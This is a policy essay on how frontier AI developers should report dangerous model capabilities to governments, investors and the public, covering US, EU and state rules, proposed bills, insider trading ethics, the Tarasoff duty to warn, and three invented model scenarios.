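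### Has the voluntary system become a licence?

Critics with very different politics describe the arrangement as a form of licensing or mandatory approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it licensing in all but name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described it to Nolan as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that events had confirmed its prediction of an involuntary approval system.

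OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready to launch, changed the launch because the government asked, and released the model widely only after officials agreed. It was free to refuse, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. A court might well strike down a formal licensing rule that no statute authorized, as Just Security expected, but when a developer agrees to a request, there is nothing for a court to review.

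The administration can answer that it penalised nobody for staying out of the framework, and that the export controls came from different powers. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The public record covers only these two cases in any detail. Protect Democracy's complaint of 1 September alleged that new models were then going through the review, and the emails support this, but outsiders don't know whether officials asked for further delays or whether any developer refused.

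On balance, "licence" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, though it is less clear that every strong model now needs permission. The present system is worse for developers than an ordinary licence in that it lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that a licence usually has. The Center for American Progress worries that, without such limits, a president could give one political party early access to a model or hold up a company he dislikes. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but such evidence would be hard to find under the present secrecy.

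Companies may also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Soon after the order, Levi and colleagues warned that developers who stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about. The framework therefore works best with companies that already talk to Washington.

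### Models that stay inside the company

California's duties are the only ones now in force that clearly apply to a model that a developer uses but never releases. The developer must report critical incidents with any of its frontier models, and every three months it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives officials a limited view of internal deployment, because they can't test the model and the office may have few people able to question the developer's summary. New York's law is expected to add similar duties in January.

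The EU's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Using a model every day to write the company's code is arguably more than prototyping, but the Act mainly covers models on the market.

The US order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, so it could cover an internal model if the developer wished. But the 30-day period is counted back from release, so it can't apply to a model with no release date. Officials also prefer models that are nearly ready to launch, which makes early access even less likely. CAISI and the British institute could test an internal model only if its developer let them.

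This matters more if developers keep their strongest models to themselves, as some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly want. That would prevent some misuse by customers, but most of the rules in the table would not apply to those models.

### Can investors still hear first?

None of these laws or agreements guarantees that a government hears about a dangerous capability before investors do. They set deadlines for telling officials but don't forbid developers from telling others first.

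Suppose OpenAI, which is still private, finds on 1 March that an unreleased model gives novices real help with a pathogen. On 2 March its finance chief tells a fund that is considering investing. The European Commission may already know that the model is large, but it may not receive the risk report until release. OpenAI's next summary to California may not be due for almost three months, and it only has to cover risks from internal use. A test result in which nobody was hurt does not count as a critical incident. OpenAI can also choose when to offer the model to CAISI, and whether to offer it at all.

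The June order comes closest to putting the government ahead of at least some investors. Anthropic shareholders such as Amazon and Google are also the kind of company that gets a model early as a trusted partner. If Anthropic submits a covered model and waits 30 days before giving it to partners, officials can test it before those shareholders can. But the order doesn't stop Anthropic from describing the model to those shareholders on the first day.

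Regulation FD now limits what Anthropic can tell selected investors, so a government that gets a model before release will usually know more about it than ordinary shareholders. But Anthropic can still tell a fund before it tells any official, if the fund agrees to keep the information confidential.

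## Proposals for compulsory notice to governments

Congress could stop developers from briefing an investment fund about a dangerous capability months before they tell any official. Several bills and published plans would require developers to report on their strongest models to the federal government. The proposals differ on what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it, what it contains, how confidential it is and what the government may do next.

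### What triggers the duty

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can count the calculations in a training run and the total is hard to dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) proposed a federal rule of this kind, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it four months later.

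However, size is a poor guide to danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) pointed out that software and tools around a model add to its abilities, so an old model could become dangerous without a new training run. The advocacy group's full plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), uses computing power mainly to decide which companies to cover. It covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

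If a test result triggers the notice, officials learn about the capability itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress require developers to report their tests for dual-use capabilities to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The weakness is that developers run the tests, so a company that wants to avoid giving notice can delay a test or choose a less rigorous one.

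In 2024 Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix proposed an earlier trigger for notice in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. Developers would tell a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed "precursory" capabilities, the lesser abilities that a model shows on the way to a dangerous one. Officials would have longer to prepare, but they would also receive many warnings about dangers that never arrived.

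Internal deployment is a third possible trigger. Anthropic gave most of its staff Claude Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model, so a duty to report internal use could have given officials most of those six weeks as advance notice. But the duty would need a definition of internal use, since a few researchers always work with a model before the rest of the company does.

The best-known argument for requiring notice of unreleased models comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Its paper *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the models known only to companies' own staff were about two months ahead of the public ones. The export controls of June named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they left out a stronger successor that reportedly finished training later that month. A notice requirement tied to release would also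 miss Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model and was founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

The institute proposes that a developer notify officials, or give them access, as soon as any of its models equals or beats the company's own best result on the government's classified hacking test, whether or not it plans to release the model. The test-based rule makes it harder for a company to escape the duty by altering a model slightly, though one that improves its models every week might send a great many notices. The institute wants similar tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models become "sufficiently advanced", which Anthropic's prospectus suggests they already are.

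The America First Policy Institute offers three options: officials could interpret the voluntary June framework as covering undisclosed models, the president could require access to them, or companies could report on them periodically, perhaps monthly. The institute assumes that the president could require access without a statute. Just Security argues that compulsory access needs one, which is a serious objection to the second option.

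The American AI Security Act uses the latest trigger, release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 18 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that it could evaluate their use in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These evaluations would be broader than the hacking test in the June order. The report, from a small site called Auton AI News, does not specify how many days before release developers would have to provide access.

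Tying notice to a model's release lets officials test something close to the finished product and fits the way developers already work. Anthropic has proposed a transparency law under which companies would publish a summary of their tests when they release a model or add a substantial new capability. Companies would not have to tell the government before the public.

### The same model under each trigger

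Suppose a model's training passes the computing threshold on day −40, and the model crosses a danger threshold in a test on day 0, a Monday. Staff start using the model on day 10, the company briefs investors on day 30, and it releases the model on day 90. The deadlines in the table are examples, and no single proposal contains all of them.

| Trigger | Deadline | When the government hears | What it knows at the investor briefing |
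|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Two weeks after training passes the threshold | By day −26 | That a large model exists |
| Test result | Four business days | By day 4 | The test result |
| Internal use | Before staff start | By day 10 | The test result, if the notice must include it |
| Calendar, monthly | End of each month | By about day 31 | Depends on the date |
| Calendar, quarterly | End of each quarter | By about day 92 | Depends on the date |
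| Release, with early access | 30 days before release | Day 60 | Nothing |
| Release, notice only | Release day | Day 90 | Nothing |
| Incident | Soon after harm occurs | Never, if nothing goes wrong | Nothing |

The government is sure to learn about the capability before investors only if the test or internal use triggers the notice. A computing trigger gives the earliest notice, but it comes on day −26, before the developer itself knows about the capability. Monthly reports come close to guaranteeing that the government learns first, but a report could still arrive the day after the investor briefing.

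If a developer releases a model 90 days after testing it, a notice due four days after the test would reach officials 56 days earlier than access required 30 days before release. Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the 56 days after Anthropic announced the project, though some had started earlier. Those partners had the model itself, whereas officials with only a written notice would know that software needed repair but could not use the model to find the flaws.

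If the developer never released the model, any notice triggered by release would never be due. Thousands of employees might then use a new Mythos-like model for a year without any notice being required under the American AI Security Act, as Mills describes it.

### Deadlines and contents

Short deadlines produce rough reports, because engineers may still be checking whether the test worked four days after a surprising result. A developer could send a brief first notice and a fuller one later, much as the EU already lets companies file an interim report.

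The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require every covered developer to report how far AI is automating the company's own AI research, both quarterly and within four business days of discovering a material change. This schedule is modeled on the SEC's quarterly reports and Form 8-K, but the reports would go to the government in confidence. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a framework from the group with the same aim, as a White House task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

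The group singles out automated research because it could speed up every other danger and advance faster than the rules. Companies would report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own and the share of those systems' output that a human examines. Estimates of how many hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced would only supplement these figures.

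Auditable figures are harder to manipulate but may not measure what matters. A company could devote half its computing power to autonomous experiments that produce nothing useful, or a small share to experiments that transform its next model. METR's staff had far more evidence from inside Anthropic than these figures would provide and were still unsure how to interpret it. Even so, officials would learn more from a steady series of comparable figures from several companies than they can today.

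The four-day filing would not cover the hacking or biology result on day 0 of the example. For those dangers, the blueprint requires each developer to publish a safety framework that includes when it will notify federal authorities. The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks, so a company could not choose to give notice only at release if the standards required it earlier. The government would also station examiners at each company, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. They might see the result before the company reported it.

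The America First Policy Institute would have companies report test scores, the computing power behind their undisclosed models, and weaknesses in their models and infrastructure. Officials could use the information about weaknesses to help companies protect themselves, but a government file listing the weak points of every leading developer would also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

### Who receives the notice

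The NSA has staff who can assess a model's hacking abilities, and it is practiced at keeping secrets. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it may sometimes prefer that a security flaw go unfixed. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has less experience with secrecy but no spying mission of that kind. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill, would send the reports to the Commerce Department.

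Other bills would rely on bodies less directly involved with the defenders. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes a Senate measure that would be enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, which mainly handles consumer protection and competition. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed private organisations would assess the safety frameworks of very large developers. Such an organisation might understand a test result better than most officials, but it can't order a hospital to update its software.

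Giving one agency every role makes it clear whom to call, but the agency's mistakes may go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes this criticism of the June order, under which the same officials set the standard and decide which models meet it. Outside assessors would help, but more people would then know about the dangerous capabilities.

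Defenders in other countries could also use early notice of dangerous capabilities. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the secret White House framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September that the US had proposed a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. The channel would cover incidents that had already happened, not test results.

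*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Noam Kolt and co-authors, proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, with different levels of detail for different recipients. For example, an official might see the full result of a biology test, while a rival developer might learn only which safeguard had failed. This reduces the harm from any one leak, but someone has to prepare and police several versions of each report.

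Secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank and keeps instructions away from attackers, but it also hides inaction. If officials received a notice on day 4 and did nothing until release, the public would have no way to find out. Under the blueprint, the government would publish only an annual report combining all the developers' filings, plus summaries of the part about safety, testing and oversight. An outsider could follow the general trend but could not tell what the government had done about a particular warning.

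### What the government may do next

A developer required only to notify the government would remain free to proceed. It would therefore have little reason to hide anything, but officials who learned something alarming might only be able to ask for a delay.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would go further with their AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the means to do this, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill was unveiled days after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Since only incidents trigger the reports, the bill would not by itself ensure that officials heard about the test on day 0.

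Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan, named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In the example, officials who heard on Friday, day 4, could block internal use before it began on day 10, but they would have to go to court by the following Monday to keep the order in force.

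If a government can halt a model, the developer has a reason to delay the test that would trigger the notice. The blueprint partly addresses this by ruling out penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, but a halt could cost the company far more than a fine. The standing examiners would probably do more to prevent delays, because they could ask why a planned test had not happened.

Governments without a power designed for this purpose may use a clumsier one. The June export controls formally applied to foreigners, but every customer lost access to Mythos and Fable. According to Mills, the Commerce Department restored access for about 100 trusted companies and agencies after two weeks and lifted the controls on 30 June.

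### Prospects in Congress

The American AI Security Act does not appear to have come to a vote. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described many rival ideas in October, when some Democrats feared that Republicans would rush a bill through after the election. The president, whose June order rejected compulsory approval, would also have to sign any bill.

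Developers are also writing proposals. In October, reporters revealed that Anthropic had drafted a federal bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the bill's safety standards, arrangements for checking compliance and effect on state laws.

### A rule that puts the government before investors

The proposals mostly set a date for telling the government, counted from some event in the model's development. A law could instead regulate the order. Neither the blueprint nor the America First Policy Institute's paper contains such a rule, so what follows is a thought experiment:

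*A developer whose tests indicate that a model has a dangerous capability may not privately describe that capability to anyone as a current or prospective investor until it has sent the test results to CAISI.*

In the example, the government would learn of the capability by day 30, which is 30 days earlier than under the release rule with early access and 60 days earlier than under notice on release day. If the law already required notice four days after the test, this rule would matter only if the developer briefed investors within those four days. If the developer told no investors, the rule would never apply, so it can't replace a deadline.

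A clear violation would be fairly easy to prove, because the notice has a time stamp and a briefing usually leaves a calendar entry and some slides. Unclear violations are harder to prove, for the same reason as in the Siebel case. A finance chief who says only that the spring release "may look different this year" has told an alert investor something, but perhaps has not described a capability. Officials would also seldom learn of a conversation unless someone present reported it. An AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley reportedly planned to bring forward in September, could help with that.

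The words "as a current or prospective investor" allow Amazon's engineers to test a model as partners even though Amazon owns shares. But the engineers can talk to the people who manage those shares, and preventing that would require an internal barrier like those banks use. Staff who own shares would have to be exempt, or the company could not run the test at all.

A developer could also comply with the rule by emailing CAISI five minutes before an investor meeting, which would achieve little. A one-week waiting period would give officials some time to act before investors are told, but it would create most of the legal difficulties.

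A notice rule without a waiting period would conflict little with securities law. Regulation FD doesn't restrict what a company tells the government, and the notice rule wouldn't restrict public statements, so a listed developer could still publish at once if an executive accidentally disclosed something. The officials who read the notice would have inside information, and the STOCK Act would bar them from trading on it. A waiting period could force a private developer to postpone a share sale already under way, because it could not yet tell the buyer about the capability, and its silence might make something it had already said misleading. A one-week delay seems tolerable, but a three-month delay could leave a company short of money.

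A free speech challenge would probably target both the delay in speech to investors and the compelled speech to the government. US courts allow more regulation of commercial speech than of political speech, and the judge in the AT&T case rejected a First Amendment attack on Regulation FD. But this rule singles out one subject and one audience, which makes courts suspicious. The government would have to show that telling it first helps defenders, which would be difficult if the notice came five minutes before the meeting. A short waiting period might therefore strengthen the government's case on this point, even though it restricts speech for longer.

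A law requiring developers to notify the government could be blocked in court if it makes them take positions on controversial questions. The Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law for this reason in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. The law made social media companies report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A notice limited to what the test was and how the model scored would be legally safer than one that required the developer to say how worried the public should be.

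The effect on small developers depends on whom the rule covers. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules, argues in *AI Model Facts* that gathering the data for an accurate disclosure takes money and staff that young companies may not have. That is a fair objection to quarterly reports, but it is weaker here because a start-up that has put a test result on a slide for investors has already gathered the data. The start-up would still need a lawyer to decide whether the result counted as dangerous, and that question could come up often because start-ups talk to investors constantly.

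Congress could exempt start-ups by using the blueprint's thresholds of 10^26 calculations and $100 million. This could also exempt the maker of a specialised model that designs viruses, because such a model can be far smaller than a frontier model. The company might well show that ability to investors first, because it would be the company's main product.

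## Arguments for telling governments, investors or the public first

A law that requires developers to tell the government before investors needs a moral reason for that order. People who object when an investment fund learns of a danger first may be objecting to different wrongs, and correcting one may not correct the others.

Suppose a listed developer finds in March that its new model can shut down hospital computers. Before releasing the model in May, it tells only one fund, which sells its shares in the developer. In June, criminals use the model against a hospital. Whoever bought those shares has lost money and can complain that the fund had an unfair trading advantage. A patient at the hospital can complain that the developer failed to warn anyone who might have protected her. A voter who owns no shares and was never ill can complain of a loss of democratic control, because a company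 decided by itself that the country would live with such a model.

If the fund had kept its shares, the buyer would have no complaint, but the hospital would have been just as unprepared. If the developer had warned both the fund and the hospital in March, the patient might have been safe, but the buyer would still have overpaid. The voter could object even if nobody lost money and every hospital was ready.

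### What is wrong with insider trading

Securities law deals with the buyer's complaint, though scholars disagree about why the fund's sale would be wrong. In 1999, Alan Strudler and Eric Orts called US insider trading law a "theoretical mess" (quoted in Douglas 2023). Moore (1990) examined the usual arguments from fairness, property and harm, and found that none justified a ban by itself.

The philosopher Patricia Werhane argued in *The Ethics of Insider Trading* (1989) that insider trading destroys competition. She drew on Adam Smith's idea that markets are fair and efficient when the two sides of a bargain are roughly evenly matched. If some traders have important information that the rest can't get, the market is like a game in which only a few players know the rules that decide who wins.

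Strudler (2009), in *The Moral Problem in Insider Trading*, doubts that unequal information is unfair in itself. He imagines Edna, an engineer who studies engines for years, discovers that most Toyotas' engines will soon melt, and bets against Toyota's shares. She knows far more than the people she trades with, but Strudler thinks she does them no wrong, because she found the flaw herself.

Strudler argued that the wrong is a kind of deception. In another of his examples, a small earthquake shakes the price tags off the goods in an antique shop, and a clerk puts a $25 tag on a $1,000 cup. A customer notices the mistake, says nothing and buys the cup. He has used information that rightly belonged to the dealer to take the dealer's money. An executive who buys shares from a shareholder while hiding company information does much the same, because that information exists for the shareholders'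 benefit.

Strudler asks only whether Edna wronged the people who traded with her. He doesn't discuss the Toyota drivers, who would want to be warned about the engines before they melted. Even if Edna traded fairly, she could still do wrong by not warning them.

Both accounts support a ban on insider trading, and Werhane's also fits Regulation FD well. But neither gives a developer a reason to warn a hospital. The developer in the example could have treated all traders fairly by telling no investor anything. If Regulation FD had forced it to disclose the danger publicly, the hospital could have learned of it too, but only because the news was public.

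### Governments first

Supporters of telling governments first can argue from three premises.

1. *Governments can organise a defence that no company can.* Health officials can order vaccines, and a cybersecurity agency can warn every power company at once. But this protects people only if the officials act. The best-known American case on the duty to warn began with a warning to officials. In August 1969 a patient told his therapist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who detained the man, thought he seemed rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her parents, and in October he killed her. This is her parents' account, as set out in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A developer that emails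 an understaffed agency and then considers its duty done could fail the public in the same way.

2. *Governments have to serve everyone, while a company serves its owners.* At most, a government has to serve everyone in its own country. It may also want to use a dangerous capability itself. In August 2026 an opinion piece in Semafor described the real use of the unpublished US framework as giving the government a head start, which could help its own hacking as well as its defences. An American may welcome that, but a hospital in Brazil that runs the same software would rather the software's maker heard first. Officials can also favour some companies over others at home, and drawing early partners from developers' customer lists does so even if nobody intends it.

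3. *Governments can keep the information from attackers.* Manion's experience with software flaws supports this, although the private briefings of 2020 about the coronavirus reached hedge funds. Secrecy also protects officials who do nothing. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, who takes the dangers of publication seriously, quotes a warning by Arthur Kantrowitz that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security. A government that hears first therefore needs a date by which it must tell the public something, or an outsider who can check what it did.

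These premises justify telling a government early when it can do something useful with the information, but not letting it decide alone how long everyone else must wait to find out.

### Investors first, or no rule at all

Few people say outright that investors should hear about a danger first. A more common view is that a company may tell whomever it likes, which in practice often means that investors are among the first to hear.

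1. *Owners pay for the work, so they have the first claim to know its results.* Paying for research gives investors a claim to honest accounts and a share of the profits. It is less clear why it should put them ahead of people whom the research endangers. The argument also applies to all the owners equally, so it can't justify briefing one fund and leaving out the rest. Once a company is listed, telling every owner is almost the same as telling the public.

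2. *Owners can restrain managers.* Sometimes they can. A private developer that wants to delay a model for a year may need its backers to pay for the delay, and telling them early could then protect the public. But owners also profit from release. Suppose releasing a model would add $50 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, with a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and costs everyone else $10 trillion.

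   owners' expected gain = 0.99 × $1,550 billion − $1,500 billion = $34.5 billion

   everyone else's expected loss = 0.01 × $10,000 billion = $100 billion

Perfectly informed owners who cared only about the value of their shares would vote for release, and most of the people who would bear the loss have no vote. Some owners are more cautious, but owning shares does not require them to be.

3. *Information belongs to whoever produced it.* The law professor Henry Manne argued from the 1960s that insider trading should be legal. His critic Homer Kripke summarised the basic idea as treating secret information as a company's asset. If that is right, a company should be as free to give a test result to a favoured fund as to give it a discount.

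Manne (1985), in *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information*, also denied that insider trading harms anyone. A shareholder who sells to pay for a house would have sold on the same day whether or not an insider was buying. The insider's trades also push the price towards what the facts justify, which helps investors put money where it is most useful. Manne thought the right to trade on inside information was a good way to reward people who create value inside large companies. He noted that hardly any companies had banned the practice when they were free to choose, and suspected that the SEC's ban mainly benefited Wall Street professionals, who would hear the news next. Regulation FD ended much of this early access 15 years later.

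The evidence on harm from insider trading is weak. Strudler discusses a comparison of countries before and after they began enforcing their insider trading laws. Raising money generally became cheaper afterwards, but the comparison could not show that enforcement was the reason.

Manne's argument about prices applies poorly to dangers, however, because a share's correct price reflects what the company will earn, and a dangerous ability can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the months around its decision to restrict Mythos, so someone relying on the share price for a warning would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

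Strudler also answers the claim that a company may give its information away. He thinks no fair contract could let managers trade on secrets, because shareholders could not protect themselves. A manager could bet against the company and then spread a rumour or quietly spoil a product, and outsiders could rarely tell bad intent from bad judgment. This worry is greater at an AI developer, where a safety manager free to bet against the company could make money if a dangerous model got out. By contrast, *Shareholder authorized inside trading* concludes that such trading is neither fraudulent nor unfair if shareholders approve it.

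Even if Manne and the defenders of shareholder approval are right, they have answered only the buyer's objection. Little is more private than what a patient tells a therapist in confidence, yet the California court still held that the therapist had to protect the woman it concerned. A company has some right to profit from a secret it owns, but that right doesn't allow it to leave people in danger to keep the secret.

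### The public first

The patient's complaint gives the public its best claim to hear early. The voter's complaint adds a separate one.

1. *People exposed to a danger have a claim to be warned.* In *Tarasoff* the court held that a therapist who decides that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. Psychiatrists objected that their predictions of violence were more often wrong than right. The court replied that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. According to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, 29 US states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and 17 more permit therapists to give a warning.

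Four years later the same court, the Supreme Court of California, limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a violent youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed young child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a neighbour's son. Five of the seven judges found that the county had no duty to warn, because the boy belonged to "a large amorphous public group of potential targets". They feared that people would ignore warnings if they heard too many. They also quoted a calculation that a test with 95% accuracy, given to 100,000 people of whom 100 would kill, would identify 95 of the killers but also 4,995 harmless people.

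   95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

Fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct. This objection is weaker for AI, because a handful of developers release a few frontier models a year, while California had more than 300,000 people on probation. But the people whom a model endangers are an extremely large and amorphous group.

Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He thought the county owed a duty of care to every child foreseeably in danger. If it could not tell which child to warn, it should have told the youth's mother, who might have watched him. This reasoning suits AI better than the majority's. A developer also does more than a therapist to cause the danger, because it made the model. In an earlier case the court had placed a duty to warn on "those who create a foreseeable peril, not readily discoverable by endangered persons". But Tobriner's argument supports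 telling the software maker before the public because, like the mother, the software maker can do something about the danger, while the patient in the hospital can't.

Lior would extend a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* to AI companies whose users seem dangerous. OpenAI suspended a user's account eight months before he or she carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia, but decided not to tell the authorities. Lior worries that if the duty is too broad, companies may avoid looking for dangerous users. The same concern applies to dangerous models, though she isn't writing about those.

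2. *People should not have to bear a serious risk without consenting to it.* A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can individually refuse to live in a world with a certain model in it. Nor could a developer wait for everyone to agree. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. With opinion so divided, consent has to mean a decision by elected representatives, and voters can't hold them to account for a danger they have never heard of. Bommasani and colleagues recommend more public transparency for a similar reason, since outsiders can then check what companies say about safety. The public doesn't have to hear first for this purpose, but it does have to hear before the decision becomes irreversible.

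3. *Publishing a danger does more good than harm.* Usually it does, but Bostrom describes several ways in which true information can cause harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can equip an attacker directly. A general idea can be enough for a skilled person, who may gain a lot just from learning that something is possible. Even well-known facts can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, because an attacker has to search through countless methods and now knows where to look.

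A developer should therefore often publish less than it knows, but this doesn't justify publishing nothing. For example, it can say it withheld a model because of a biological risk without naming the pathogen. Bostrom points out that clumsy suppression can backfire, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, and made it a bestseller. He also notes that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that rules restricting information have often served special interests.

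### Everyone at once

Telling everyone at once avoids having to choose who hears first, and it is close to what Regulation FD requires when a listed company gives information to investors.

1. *Equal access to information is fair.* Werhane would agree about markets. Strudler would reply that people willingly buy and sell shares against Warren Buffett, who nearly always knows more than they do. But suppose Werhane is right. Equal access is then what traders owe one another because they are competing. A hospital isn't competing with the criminals who want to break into it, and it has no reason to treat them fairly.

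2. *If everyone hears together, nobody has a head start.* That would be true only if everyone needed the same amount of time to use the news. Suppose criminals need 10 days to turn a published flaw into an attack, and a hospital needs 60 days to test and install the repair. If both hear on the same day, the hospital is exposed for 50 days. It has to hear 50 days earlier to be ready when they are. Equal access favours whoever can act fastest, and repairing things is often slower than breaking them.

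The premise about head starts holds much better when there is no attacker.

### Three invented models

The four positions are easier to compare using specific cases. In each case below, a developer has just found out what an unreleased model can do.

| | Finds software flaws | Helps make a pathogen | Replaces office workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Misuse | Misuse | Ordinary use |
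| Who can reduce it | Software makers | Health officials, companies that make DNA to order, and the developer | Workers, unions, employers and legislators |
| Time they need | Weeks or months | Years | Years |
| What an attacker learns from a public warning | That it is worth hurrying | Where to look | Nothing |

#### The model that finds flaws

Suppose the model has found 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the software's makers can repair 10 a day. A rival's model will be able to find the same flaws in 120 days. If the developer tells only the makers, they finish on day 100, and users have 20 days to install the last repairs. If it announces the ability to everyone on the first day, rivals may hurry and succeed by day 80, when 200 flaws are still open. But publicity may also speed up the repairs. At 15 a day, the makers would finish on day 67, before the rivals succeed, and the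 announcement would have done no harm.

A developer seldom knows in advance which effect will be larger, so it should first tell the people who can fix the flaws, as in an ordinary embargo. It should tell the government soon afterwards, because the government can prepare hospitals and power companies to install updates quickly. The government doesn't need the details of each flaw to do this, and withholding them until the makers have finished their repairs would keep its own hackers from using them. The public should hear by a date that the developer sets at the start, so that slow companies can't prolong the secrecy. Investors can wait for the public announcement, and any who hear earlier as partners should promise not to trade.

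#### The model that helps with a pathogen

In this case the developer finds that its model gives novices real help with a dangerous virus, and effective defences would take years.

Ordinary people can do very little with a detailed warning. If 100 million people read it, and one in ten million wants to cause an epidemic and has some skill, it reaches ten of them. Officials can privately contact the few hundred specialists who could work on a defence, so a public warning isn't needed to reach them. The government should therefore hear first, followed by the specialists and DNA companies that the government or the developer selects. The developer's role matters most, because for now it can prevent misuse by keeping the model secure and not releasing it.

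Voters would have a strong objection to this order. Secrecy about software flaws ends once they are repaired, but officials could claim for years that it was too soon to disclose a dangerous biological capability. An independent body, such as an outside evaluator or a committee of legislators, should be able to check whether officials are acting. The public should also learn within months that the developer has withheld a model for biological reasons, with no method or pathogen named. An attacker would gain little from that, since Anthropic already disclosed in its prospectus that its best models could help people make biological weapons. Investors can learn the same general fact at the same time, and the only other thing they need to know is that sales will be late.

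One objection to telling governments first is that a government might want the capability for itself. Most countries have signed a treaty that bans biological weapons, but the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme after signing it. This risk is a reason to give officials the test result and help with defences, but not the model itself unless they need it for testing.

#### The model that replaces workers

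The last model can do most of what bookkeepers and customer service staff do, at a tenth of the cost. Bookkeepers would lose their jobs because the model works as intended, not because anyone misuses it or loses control of it, so it isn't a dangerous capability in the sense used so far. The laws on catastrophic risk therefore don't require the developer to tell anyone, and Bommasani and colleagues expressly left the effects on work out of their report. US law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but that duty falls on the company that dismisses people, not on the developer.

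Early warning would help the people at risk more in this case than in the other two. A bookkeeper could save money, retrain or turn down a mortgage, and a union could negotiate before its members lost their jobs. Legislators could change unemployment benefits. There is no attacker to keep the news from, so the main reason for telling the government privately does not apply.

Private investors would gain the most if only they were told. They could sell shares in outsourcing companies to people who didn't know, and buy into the developer before its sales rose. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2023, when Anthropic gave prospective investors its private forecast about automating the economy.

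The developer of this model should tell everyone at once, as soon as it has results it trusts. One risk is that rivals would learn how good the model is, but that would take away some of the developer's lead without harming workers. A more serious risk is that a forecast about jobs can easily be wrong. A model that can do a task in a test may take years to change how offices work, and a student who gives up accountancy because of a mistaken forecast is harmed too. The developer should therefore publish which tasks the model did, how often it succeeded and what it will cost, and leave predictions about employment to people who don't profit from them.

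#### One model with all three abilities

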